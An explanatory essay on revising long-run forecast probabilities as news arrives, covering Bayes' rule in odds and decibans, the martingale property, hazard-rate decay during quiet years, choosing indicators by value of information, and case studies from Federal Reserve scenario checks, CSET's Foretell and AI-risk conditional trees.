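# Updating long-run forecast probabilities from news and indicator events

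## The question and the arithmetic of revising a probability

A long-run forecast gives the probability that a stated outcome will happen by a date years away, such as a treaty being in force by 2035 or an AI system being able to do most office work by 2032. Governments, companies and research groups use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for, and have to revise them as news arrives. When a company signs a contract or a regulator acts, for example, they have to decide whether last month's forecast of 20% should change.

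A *scenario* is a stated outcome with a date and a test of whether it has happened. An *event* is a single piece of news that may bear on the scenario. The forecaster's probability for the scenario before taking the event into account is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. The question is how far apart the prior and posterior should be.

### Slow answers and weak news

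Long-run forecasters may wait decades to find out whether they were wrong. In 1988 and again in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-informed outsiders how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The last of these questions came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers of 13 people from the first round and 34 from the second. Error, measured as the squared gap between probability and outcome, grew with the horizon on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

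Even after a wait that long, forecasters learn less than they might hope, because history runs only once. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the years 1997 to 2022 whether the risk of nuclear war was 5% a year and the world got lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is still more than one in four.

Newer exercises have the same problem. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity drew 169 experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, with the next batch due in 2030. The results so far don't show whose long-run views deserve trust, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk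 were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that many were too imprecise to judge.

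Forecasters can turn to questions about short-run indicators, which resolve sooner, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes these questions as "of debatable relevance" to the long-run outcome. Most of the events in a given week's news about a scenario for 2032 would have happened in much the same way whether or not the scenario comes true.

A forecaster can keep a bad habit of revision for ten years without anyone noticing, because the outcome comes too late to correct it. Arithmetic provides a partial standard in the meantime. A forecaster can use it to check whether a move from 20% to 40% fits what they believe about the news, but not whether 20% was a sensible place to start. People seldom record those beliefs. Tetlock and colleagues complain that even the scholars who debate whether long-range forecasting works at all have never specified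 how much a given result would change their minds.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take an example in which every number is invented. The scenario is that by 31 December 2032 a single AI data-centre site in the European Union draws 3 gigawatts of power, roughly what three large nuclear reactors produce. On 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives it 20%. The event to watch for is that during 2027 some operator signs a contract for a 1-gigawatt grid connection at one EU site. The forecaster thinks such a contract has a 60% chance of appearing if the scenario will come true and a 30% chance if it will not. (Arriving at figures like these for a real event is much harder than using them.)

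Of 1,000 imagined futures, the scenario comes true in 200, and the contract appears in 120 of those. The contract also appears in 240 of the 800 futures where the scenario does not come true. That makes 360 futures with the contract, and the scenario comes true in 120 of them, so the posterior once the contract appears is one in three.

Odds give the same answer faster. The *odds* of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* of an event is how probable the event is if the scenario will come true, divided by how probable it is if it will not: here 0.6/0.3, or 2. Bayes' rule then reads

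posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.5/1.5 is 33.3%.

The two chances enter the formula only as a ratio. If the forecaster had put them at 6% and 3%, the contract would have been a far bigger surprise, but the posterior would still have been 33.3%. A rare and dramatic event can therefore be poor evidence if it would have been about equally rare either way. *What if you are not Bayesian?* (Goodwin, Önkal and Stekler, 2017) used recession indicators with different ratios. The best gave a warning with probability 0.8 if a recession was coming and 0.2 if not, a ratio of 4. For the middling one, the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.35, a ratio of about 1.9. The worst gave a warning half the time in either case, a ratio of 1, so its warnings were no reason to revise the probability. The 54 business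 students and managers who revised their own recession probabilities with these indicators departed from Bayes' rule, but seldom by enough to seriously harm the investment decision they faced, so a rough revision may be enough when the decision is coarse.

Alan Turing explained the rule by the same kind of counting in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper that an editor typeset and released in 2015. In a blog post, the National Archives dates its writing to between 1941 and 1942 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. In one of Turing's examples, strong evidence makes a hypothesis with a very low prior probable. Three messages in a new cipher all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places. Turing guesses that the chance of the cipher having a rule that puts those letters there is one in five million. But if the letters fell at random, the chance of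 all three messages agreeing with the rule would be one in 676³, or about one in 309 million, so the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

Turing then calls the argument partly fallacious because it assumes that either the rule holds or the letters are random, when there are other possibilities, including theories that nobody has suggested yet. A forecaster can make the same mistake in the data-centre example. "The scenario does not come true" covers futures in which the largest European site stops at 2.5 gigawatts, the giant sites go to the Gulf instead, or investment in AI collapses. A grid contract in 2027 is quite likely in the first and unlikely in the last. The forecaster's 30% has to be an average of the contract's probability in each future, weighted by how probable that future is. Someone who pictures only the collapse will set it too low and make the contract look like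 stronger evidence than it is.

### Weight of evidence

Suppose a second forecaster had started at 2% and agreed with the first that the contract doubles the odds. The second forecaster's odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0408, a probability of 3.9%. The first forecaster has moved 13 percentage points and the second about two, even though they interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior after a ratio of 2 | Change in percentage points | Log-odds before and after, in decibans |
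|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0204 | 3.9% | 1.9 | −16.9, −13.9 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 33.3% | 13.3 | −6.0, −3.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0, 3.0 |
| 80% | 4 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 6.0, 9.0 |
| 98% | 49 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 16.9, 19.9 |

Percentage points are a poor measure of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good illustrates this in *Weight of Evidence* by adding 25 points to 50%, 75% and 90%. Moving from 50% to 75% requires a likelihood ratio of 3. Moving from 75% to 100% requires certainty, which no finite likelihood ratio can produce. Adding 25 points to 90% gives 115%, which is impossible for a probability.

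The last column of the table uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so an event adds the same amount whatever probability the forecaster started from. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, calls that amount the weight of evidence, and his version of Bayes' rule is that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Turing's unit is the *deciban*. A ratio's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm, by analogy with the decibel, and the name comes from Banbury, the town where the codebreakers had their scoring sheets printed. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, 4 is about 6, 10 is exactly 10, and 20 is about 13. Ratios below 1 have negative values.

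Turing's own illustration also starts from one in five, or −6 decibans. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of men who die of something else. He adds that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Learning that a certain man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3, which adds 4.3 decibans. Learning that his father died of heart failure adds 3.8, and learning that he slept on the ground floor adds 10. These add up to 18.1, and subtracting the initial 6 leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 (94%). Adding the decibans is valid only because Turing assumes that the three facts are independent of one another, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not, a condition that news about one industry rarely meets.

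Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive, though this was an impression and not an experimental result. Half a deciban of evidence in favor of an event raises its probability from 20% to about 22%, and a whole deciban raises it to about 24%. A rise from 20% to 22% is therefore close to the limit of what anyone could claim to sense in a piece of news, while a rise from 2% to 4% means that the evidence has slightly more than doubled the odds.

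The scale also excludes 0% and 100%, which lie infinitely far out. Zero odds stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so no event can change a forecast of 0%. It is easy to give such a forecast by accident. In the 1988 and 1997 rounds, forecasters used a scale marked only in tenths and were told to round small chances down, and 65% of their judgements came out as zero.

### Why today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

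On 1 January 2027 the forecaster can already work out what probability to assign at the end of the year. If the contract appears, the probability will be 33.3%. If it does not appear, that is also evidence. Its absence has a 40% chance if the scenario will come true and a 70% chance if not, a ratio of 0.57, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.143 and the probability to 12.5%. The contract appears in 360 of the 1,000 futures, so the forecaster has a 36% chance of ending the year at 33.3% and a 64% chance of ending it at 12.5%. The weighted average is 12 + 8 = 20%, which equals the forecaster's current probability.

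The average of the revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the original probability. The scenario comes true in 200 of the 1,000 futures, and sorting the futures into those with a contract and those without cannot change that total. Economists and statisticians describe this by calling beliefs a martingale, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that the expected posterior equals the prior for any signal.

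A likely upward move must therefore be small, or else the possible downward move must be large. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* emphasizes this balance. Suppose a routine announcement has a 90% chance of appearing and would raise the forecast from 20% to 21%. Its failure to appear must then lower the forecast to 11%. A forecaster who raises the probability with each expected piece of good news, but ignores it when one fails to arrive, is breaking the rule even if every increase looks modest.

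A forecaster also cannot coherently hold 20% today while expecting, on average, to hold 30% by Christmas. If the news that would justify the move is already foreseeable, its effect belongs in today's forecast. People who resist this usually point out, correctly, that an event that is really going to happen will produce more and more signs of itself. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) states both that further observations raise the probability of the true hypothesis on average and that the forecaster's own expected probability stays the same. In the example, the average year-end forecast is 25% if the scenario is going to come true and 18.75% if it is not. The forecaster doesn't know which case is real but thinks the second is four times as likely, so the average across both is 20%.

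A related result of Turing's is that if the scenario will not come true, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 over everything that might happen. In this example, the average is 0.3 × 2 plus 0.7 × 0.57, which is 1 after rounding. Good recommends this as a check on the calculation. It takes a minute for a forecaster who has written down a ratio for each way an event could turn out, and if the figures don't average 1, at least one of them is wrong.

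The averaging rule excludes only drift that the forecaster could have predicted. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before, and a run of real surprises could justify a shift of that size. But an expert who gave a probability for some fixed year in the later survey, and privately expected to give a higher one next time, would be violating the rule. A single forecast that climbs for years is little evidence either way, but across many forecasts the predictable part of the movement should disappear. The rule can therefore be tested without waiting for outcomes. *Martingale Score* (2025) does this for language models by checking whether the prior alone predicts the direction of the revision.

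## Stating the scenario, the starting probability and the effect of time passing

The data-centre scenario is less precise than it sounds, because two people could read the same electricity meter in 2032 and disagree about whether the scenario had come true. A site might reach 3 gigawatts for an hour but average only 2. It might consist of four neighbouring buildings with different owners, run partly on its own gas turbines, or rent half its machines to ordinary cloud customers. A forecaster who leaves these points open will have to settle them later, after the news has made one answer more convenient than the other.

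### A test, a list of alternatives and a catch-all

A test should be clear enough for a stranger to apply. Here it might require that the buildings on one continuous plot average at least 3 gigawatts over 30 consecutive days, counting both grid and on-site power, and that most of the power runs AI hardware. It should also specify the source that settles the matter, such as the grid operator's figures, and a fallback if nobody publishes any. These details affect the probability. A one-hour peak of 3 gigawatts is easier to reach than a 30-day average, so a 20% forecast for one version of the test does not apply to the other.

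The forecaster also needs a list of what could happen instead. The alternatives have to exclude one another, or the forecaster will count the same future twice. "Europe's grid is too slow" and "the giant sites go to the Gulf" don't exclude each other, since both could be true. Alternatives with measurable boundaries work better. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the event is the 1-gigawatt grid contract in 2027.

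| Situation at the end of 2032 | Starting probability | Chance of the contract | Probability after the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| An EU site has reached 3 GW | 20% | 60% | 33.3% |
| The largest EU site has reached 1 GW but not 3 GW | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
| No EU site has reached 1 GW, but a site elsewhere has reached 3 GW | 25% | 20% | 13.9% |
| Neither has happened, and world spending on AI data centres is below its 2027 level | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
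| Anything else | 15% | 30% | 12.5% |

The 30% chance of a contract if the scenario fails is the weighted average of the last four rows. A contract raises the probability of the second row almost as much as that of the first, so it is only moderate evidence for the scenario.

The last row is the catch-all, mainly for futures nobody has thought of, though it also includes a few that someone could describe, such as AI work moving to many small sites. Without it, the forecaster would have to share its 15 points among the other rows, which would raise the scenario to 23.5% for no good reason. The likelihood of a grid contract is hard to estimate in a future nobody has described, so the table uses the average of the three described alternatives.

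A catch-all also helps account for news that was unlikely in all the described futures. Suppose something happens that had a 2% chance in each of the four described futures and a 10% chance in the catch-all. The catch-all's probability then rises from 15% to 47%, and the forecaster should work out what kind of future would make such news more likely and add a row for it.

### Detecting a missing scenario

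Central banks have developed a formal check for gaps of this kind. Their staff write scenarios, such as a credit crunch or a foreign slowdown, usually without probabilities. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve discussion paper, examined the scenarios that Fed staff wrote for the interest-rate committee in December 2007 and December 2018. Each scenario came with a figure for economic growth over the following year. Adrian and colleagues turned each figure into a probability distribution by changing the staff's main forecast as little as possible to match it. They then mixed the distributions, choosing the weights that brought the mixture closest to an independent statistical forecast from the New York Fed, which they call the reference.

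The method measures how close the mixture is to the reference by how hard it would be to tell them apart. An ideal judge sees a growth figure drawn at random from one of the two distributions and has to say which it came from. If the distributions are identical, the judge is wrong half the time. The method chooses the weights that make the judge's expected error as large as possible.

The mixture also includes an artificial "backstop" scenario with no narrative. Its median is the middle of the other scenarios' medians, and its spread covers the range from the most pessimistic scenario to the most optimistic. A large weight on the backstop is a sign that the written scenarios leave something out. In 2007 it received 27%, the same as the staff's main forecast and the most the method allowed. Even with the backstop included, the set was 28–29% incomplete, measured by how poorly the mixture overlapped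 with the reference. In 2018 the backstop received 8% and the set was about 9% incomplete. The 2007 set lacked a severe downturn, though a US recession began that same month. In its worst scenario, the economy shrank by only 0.4%.

This result is less impressive because the New York Fed calculated the 2007 reference years later. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) repeated their exercise with two forecasts that were available at the time. A New York Fed staff forecast implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink, while a survey of professional forecasters implied 7%. The credit-crunch scenario received a weight of 24% against the staff forecast and 1% against the survey. The scenario set was incomplete by 31% against the staff forecast, for which it was too mild, and by 26% against the survey, for which it was too gloomy. The check can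 therefore find a missing disaster only if the reference already gives that disaster some probability.

Adrian and colleagues show that the weights are probabilities if the scenarios exclude one another, cover every possibility and come from the same model as the reference. Otherwise, a weight measures how much a scenario improves the mixture's fit. In December 2007, a "greater housing correction" scenario received a weight of about 1% against both references because it was so close to the main forecast that it added almost nothing.

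In *Towards a method for guiding monetary policy in times of great uncertainty* (2026), the Banque de France economist Stéphane Lhuissier applied the method to the euro area's June 2025 scenarios, which differed in how severe US tariffs would be. The artificial "Other" scenario received a probability of about 30%, as much as the main forecast and more than twice as much as the severe scenario. The reference is a survey of forecasters, so this result means the forecasters had in mind possibilities that the official scenarios did not cover.

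A forecaster can run a rough version of this check on the data-centre scenario. If an independent trend model gives a 15% chance that some European site will pass 5 gigawatts, and none of the forecaster's scenarios leads to that outcome, then a scenario is missing. A backstop would improve the fit without explaining anything, so Adrian and colleagues generally prefer to look at where the gap is, write a scenario for it and run the check again.

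### Setting the starting probability

The forecaster still needs a reason for starting at 20%. The number can come from a *base rate*, the frequency of the outcome in similar past cases, such as the share of large industrial projects in Europe that reached their planned size on time. The base rate depends on which projects count as similar, and aluminium smelters, nuclear plants and American AI campuses may give very different figures. The number can also come from a model that combines separate estimates, such as how fast the largest sites grow and how long the wait is for a grid connection.

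The sources often disagree. In December 2018 the Fed's main economic model forecast growth of 1.1% for the following year, while the staff, who use several models and their own judgment, forecast 2.4%. If the base rate for the data-centre scenario suggests 10% and the model suggests 35%, averaging the two in log-odds gives just under 20%. Weighting them equally is a judgment, and the forecaster should write down both inputs so that the average can be recalculated if one is later corrected.

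There is some reason to choose a lower starting probability. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that people on the public forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus overestimated the chance that questions would resolve positively, and that the bias seemed to grow with the time left until resolution. The analysis includes a caveat that its conclusions are limited, and the bias may partly reflect which questions people choose to ask. I would not apply a fixed discount based on this evidence, but a forecaster whose 20% came mostly from intuition should take it seriously.

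### When nothing happens

Suppose two years pass and no European site reaches 3 gigawatts. Whether the probability should fall depends on when the outcome could have arrived.

The simplest assumption is a constant *hazard rate*. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. A 20% chance over six years means an 80% chance that the outcome does not happen in that time. The sixth root of 0.8 is about 0.963, so the chance in any one year is about 3.7%. If two years pass without the outcome, four remain, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.8^(4/6), or 13.8%.

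This fall is consistent with the rule that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. On 1 January 2027, there is a 7.2% chance that the outcome occurs within two years, which takes the forecast to 100%, and a 92.8% chance that it does not, which leaves the forecast at 13.8%. The weighted average is 20%. A sound forecast will therefore usually show a long run of small declines, so steady downward drift is not by itself a sign of irrationality.

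With a constant hazard rate, the chance for the coming year stays at 3.7% however long the wait. In many searches it rises instead. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, used the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. In general, if the starting chance is L and i of the n drawers have turned out empty, the two chances are

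in the desk: L(n − i) / (n − iL)

in the next drawer: L / (n − iL)

The psychologists gave versions of this problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students. Only 12 got both directions right, and none got the numbers right. In two-thirds of the answers, the student held one of the two chances constant. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points from the desk's 80% for every empty drawer, which gives 40% after four drawers instead of the correct 67%.

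Students did much better when the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was certain to be in one of the ten. A third of one group then solved the problem, though none of them could apply the method to the bus. The data centre forecast can also be pictured as a desk, with six unlocked drawers for the years 2027 to 2032 and 24 locked ones, so the chance of finding the outcome in an unlocked drawer is 20%. After two drawers turn out to be empty, four of the remaining 28 are unlocked. The probability of the outcome by the end of 2032 has then fallen to 14.3%, while the chance for the coming year has risen from 3.3% to 3.6%.

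Neither calculation suits a site that takes years to build. If no operator could reach 3 gigawatts before 2031, then no site would reach that size in 2027 or 2028, whether or not the scenario eventually comes true. The likelihood ratio for those two years is therefore 1, and the forecast should stay at 20%. Applying a constant hazard rate would wrongly lower it. The forecast should fall when an expected early step fails to appear, such as a building permit or the 2027 grid contract, whose absence lowered the forecast to 12.5%.

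In the remaining case, the forecaster does not know the hazard rate. Each quiet year then leaves less time for the event and is also evidence that the rate is low. The forecaster can conveniently express this uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a family of curves over possible hazard rates with two parameters, called shape and rate. With shape 1 and rate 24 years, the average hazard is about 4.2% a year, low values are the most likely, and the chance of t quiet years is 24/(24 + t). For six years that is 24/30, or 80%, which matches the starting forecast. Each quiet year adds one to the 24. After two of them, the chance of four more is 26/30, so the scenario's probability is 4/30, or 13.3%. In the desk analogy, the total stays at 30 because the empty drawers are added to the locked ones.

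| Assumption about timing | Chance for 2027, at the start | Chance for 2029, after two quiet years | Chance by the end of 2032, after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known hazard rate | 3.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Every year equally likely in advance | 3.3% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Possible only in 2031 or 2032 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Unknown hazard rate | 4.0% | 3.7% | 13.3% |

Three of the four final figures are within a percentage point of each other. For a scenario at 20%, deciding whether the outcome could have happened early matters far more than choosing which formula to use if it could.

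Quiet years can also supply a starting probability for something that has never happened, though the result depends heavily on when the count begins. An editor's note to the online transcript of Falk and colleagues quotes a 2012 example by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who treated the 56 years since the Dartmouth conference on AI as tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin came up "AI" in 10% of years, the chance of 56 years without it would be 0.3%, so the record is strong evidence against rates that high. It gives almost no help in judging whether to expect AI in 200 years or in 2 million. Muehlhauser and Salamon add that the result changes with the starting point, and mention a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence as an alternative. Putting 56 in place of 24 in the gamma formula gives about a 10% chance of AI in the next six years. Counting from the 2008 conference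 leaves four quiet years and gives 60%.

### Letting a forecast fall automatically

Since the effect of a quiet month is predictable, software can apply it. A forecaster could submit a curve instead of a single number, and the forecast would follow it until the next revision. *Decay Functions*, a post in a series about building an AI forecasting bot, describes a system in which a language model first sorts questions by how the event's likelihood changes over time. Questions with no clear pattern get a constant hazard rate. Negotiations with a deadline get a rising rate. In the post's example of a US debt-ceiling deal, 90% of the probability falls in the last two weeks, so the forecast should barely move for most of the year. Ceasefires get a falling rate because they are most likely to collapse early. A 40% chance of collapse within a year might drop to 10% or lower after six peaceful months.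 The bot leaves out a fourth pattern, in which the danger is concentrated around a scheduled event such as a military exercise, because an AI might overreact to events.

For a constant hazard rate, the bot subtracts probability in proportion to the time elapsed. This takes the data-centre forecast to 13.3% after two years, close enough to the correct 13.8%. The shortcut fails at higher probabilities. A forecast of 80% with half its time gone would drop to 40%, when a constant hazard rate implies 55%. The students made the same subtraction with the drawers. Proportional decay is exactly right for an unknown hazard rate with a gamma prior of shape 1, but the post's example of a constant hazard is earthquakes, where a quiet year should not lower the rate.

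People seem to lower their probabilities less smoothly than a formula would. One question on Good Judgment Open asked whether the Venezuelan authorities would detain the opposition leader Juan Guaidó before 1 January 2021. The crowd's probability fell more slowly than a formula for an unknown hazard rate implied, and it fell in jumps. A single question can't show whether the crowd was inattentive or had reasons to expect a late arrest, but inattention is at least plausible. A forecaster quoted in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* admits to being slow to revise, especially on unfamiliar topics. The same forecaster is likely to revise when a question gets a lot of interest and reaches the front page, which doesn't happen in quiet periods.

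Automatic decay would fill the gap, but it does more harm than neglect if it assumes the wrong timing. A constant hazard rate would cut the data-centre forecast to 7.2% by the end of 2030, before any site could have opened. The forecaster can avoid this by writing down the expected path of the probability along with the test. Suppose the outcome is possible only in 2031 and 2032, and has the same chance of happening in each year if it has not happened already. The path then stays at 20% through 2030 and falls to 10.6% if 2031 passes without the outcome. Any earlier change would come from news about permits, contracts and construction.

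## Choosing the indicators before the news arrives

On 1 January 2027, the forecaster can already list the permits, contracts and construction starts that should change the data-centre forecast. An *indicator* is an event or measured quantity that the forecaster picks in advance because it should distinguish the scenario from its alternatives. The forecaster gives each indicator a date and two probabilities: how likely it is by that date if the scenario will come true, and how likely it is if not. The 1-gigawatt grid contract, for example, has probabilities of 60% and 30%.

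Forecasters have to list their indicators before the news arrives because, once an event has happened, people can usually argue that it supports either side. If the EU caps the power use of data centres in 2028, someone who expects the sites to be built can argue that regulators wouldn't bother with a cap otherwise, while a doubter can argue that the cap will prevent them from being built.

In forecasts of AI risk, a "warning shot" is an incident in which an AI system does serious but not catastrophic harm. It suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked 11 people who were worried about AI to forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, depending on whether AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. In ten-minute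 forecasts, the group's median was 37% if the incidents happened and 23% if they did not. In forecasts that took about an hour, the median was 17% if they happened and 23% if they did not, so more time to think reversed the direction of the update. Someone who waits for the incidents before deciding what they mean could therefore justify either raising or lowering the forecast.

A list also helps forecasters notice when an expected event hasn't happened. News outlets rarely report that no operator signed a grid contract this year, so the date beside the indicator is a reminder to lower the forecast.

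Writing down how likely an indicator event is, and what the forecast would be with and without it, also tests the starting probability. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of someone who starts at 10% and then makes these estimates. Weighted by the chance of the event, the two forecasts average 13%, when they should average 10%. At least one of the numbers has to change, and it may well be the starting 10%.

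### What an indicator is worth

A forecaster can't follow every indicator and needs a way to rank them. The product p(1 − p), where p is the scenario's probability, is a simple measure of uncertainty. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. At 20% it is 0.16.

If the grid contract appears, the forecast rises to 33.3% and the product rises to 0.222, so the forecaster is less certain than before. If no contract appears, the forecast falls to 12.5% and the product falls to 0.109. The chances of these outcomes are 36% and 64%, so the expected product is 0.15, which is 0.01 below its current value of 0.16. This expected fall is the indicator's *value of information*. Knowing for certain whether the scenario would come true would remove the whole 0.16, so the indicator provides about 6% of the reduction that perfect information would.

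There is a shortcut. If a and b are the indicator's chances with and without the scenario, and q is its overall chance, then

share of the oracle's value = p(1 − p)(a − b)² / q(1 − q)

For the contract this is 0.16 × 0.09 / (0.36 × 0.64), or 6.25%. The table compares it with three other invented indicators.

| Indicator | Chance if the scenario will come true | Chance if not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not | Share of the oracle's value |
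|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW grid contract during 2027 | 60% | 30% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Some operator applies to build a 3 GW site by the end of 2028 | 95% | 50% | 32.2% | 2.4% | 13.4% |
| The EU lets giant AI sites skip the grid queue during 2027 | 10% | 1% | 71.4% | 18.5% | 4.8% |
| A head of government calls for more AI data centres during 2027 | 95% | 90% | 20.9% | 11.1% | 0.5% |

The queue exemption has a likelihood ratio of 10 and would make the biggest headline, but its probability is below 3%, so the forecaster should expect to learn less from it than from the contract. The building application is the best of the four indicators even though its ratio is only 1.9. Almost all of its advantage comes from the possibility that nobody applies, which would nearly rule out the scenario.

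The calculation can also give useless indicators high scores. "An EU site reaches 2.9 gigawatts in November 2032" would score close to 100% because it is nearly the same as the scenario, but it would resolve too late to be useful. An indicator needs to resolve early and measure something other than the outcome itself.

Studies of AI risk use a version of this score with logarithms in place of p(1 − p). Rosenberg and colleagues chose it because many of their forecasters worked with tiny probabilities, and they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The choice makes little difference for a scenario at 20%, where the grid contract scores 6.0% on the logarithmic scale.

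### Foretell's three worlds for 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to build a public system of indicators in 2020. Its Foretell project had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described three ways technology and security might look five years later. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the US and China have risen and a shrunken AI industry depends on defence money. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions have eased and AI companies thrive with remote staff around the world. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions have risen but the AI industry is booming. Aiken and Page left out a world with low tensions and a weak AI industry.

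They broke each world into predictors, which are trends that should appear within three to 18 months if that world was emerging. Most predictors are too vague to measure, so they assigned one or more metrics to each. For rising US–China tensions, these included trade volume, visas for Chinese workers, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's crowd then forecast the metrics.

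*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) compared the crowd's forecasts with statistical projections of historical trends. The crowd expected US–China goods trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, gave a "trend departure" of 0.9. The four metrics for tensions averaged 0.6. Forecast defence spending on AI research was also above trend, at 0.2. Both results made the Virtually Integrated world look less likely and left the other two in what Page and colleagues called a close battle. A mild rise in commercial AI investment favoured the Tense Economic-Security Balance.

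The method measures how surprising a trend is, but not how well it separates the scenarios. Nobody wrote down how likely $505 billion of trade would be in each of the three worlds. Trade can't help to choose between the two leading worlds, because both have rising tensions. The lack of likelihoods matters most for remote software jobs, whose trend departure was 5.2, far larger than any other. Growth in remote work was a predictor of the Virtually Integrated world. A simple average of each world's predictors, counting departures in the wrong direction as negative, gives Virtually Integrated 0.9, the Tense Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. Virtually Integrated, which the written analysis had nearly ruled out, would have ranked first because of one metric during a pandemic. Page and colleagues decided not to combine predictors into a score for each scenario, because they thought this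 would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them.

2025 broadly resembled the Tense Economic-Security Balance more than the other worlds. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) puts goods trade between the two countries at $414.7 billion for the year, with American exports to China down 25.8% from 2024, and the AI industry was booming. This is a modest success for Foretell, which still had two worlds in contention and leaned slightly towards the right one. The result is hard to score, though, because Aiken and Page described each world in a paragraph with no test of whether it had come true. The paragraph for this world claims, for example, that security versus commerce would become the defining political issue in the United States.

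The forecasts of individual metrics are easier to check. For 2020, the crowd expected trade of $491 billion, while the trend projection implied about $622 billion. The actual figure in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners* was $560.1 billion. The crowd was right that trade would fall below trend, but it overestimated the shortfall and missed by slightly more than the projection did. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* (2021) reports that the crowd did better overall on the first 16 metric questions to resolve. Accurate forecasts of metrics are of limited use, though, if the metrics are weak evidence about the scenario.

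For CSET's next trial, described in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) interviewed people who had a stake in the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley and disagreed about it. He used the interviews to decide what the crowd should forecast. He noted that crowd forecasting was not yet a regular part of policymaking, partly because policymakers care about big questions that nobody can forecast directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* adds that the US intelligence community's earlier tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance.

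### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts what would change their minds. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would shift this probability substantially, usually one for each of three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, they gave the new probability of extinction if it happened. The answers form a tree in which each branch assumes the ones before it.

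A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with exact tests and adjusted the thresholds so that both answers were plausible. This adjustment is worthwhile because, by the formula above, an indicator that is almost certain to happen, or almost certain not to, usually changes the forecast little.

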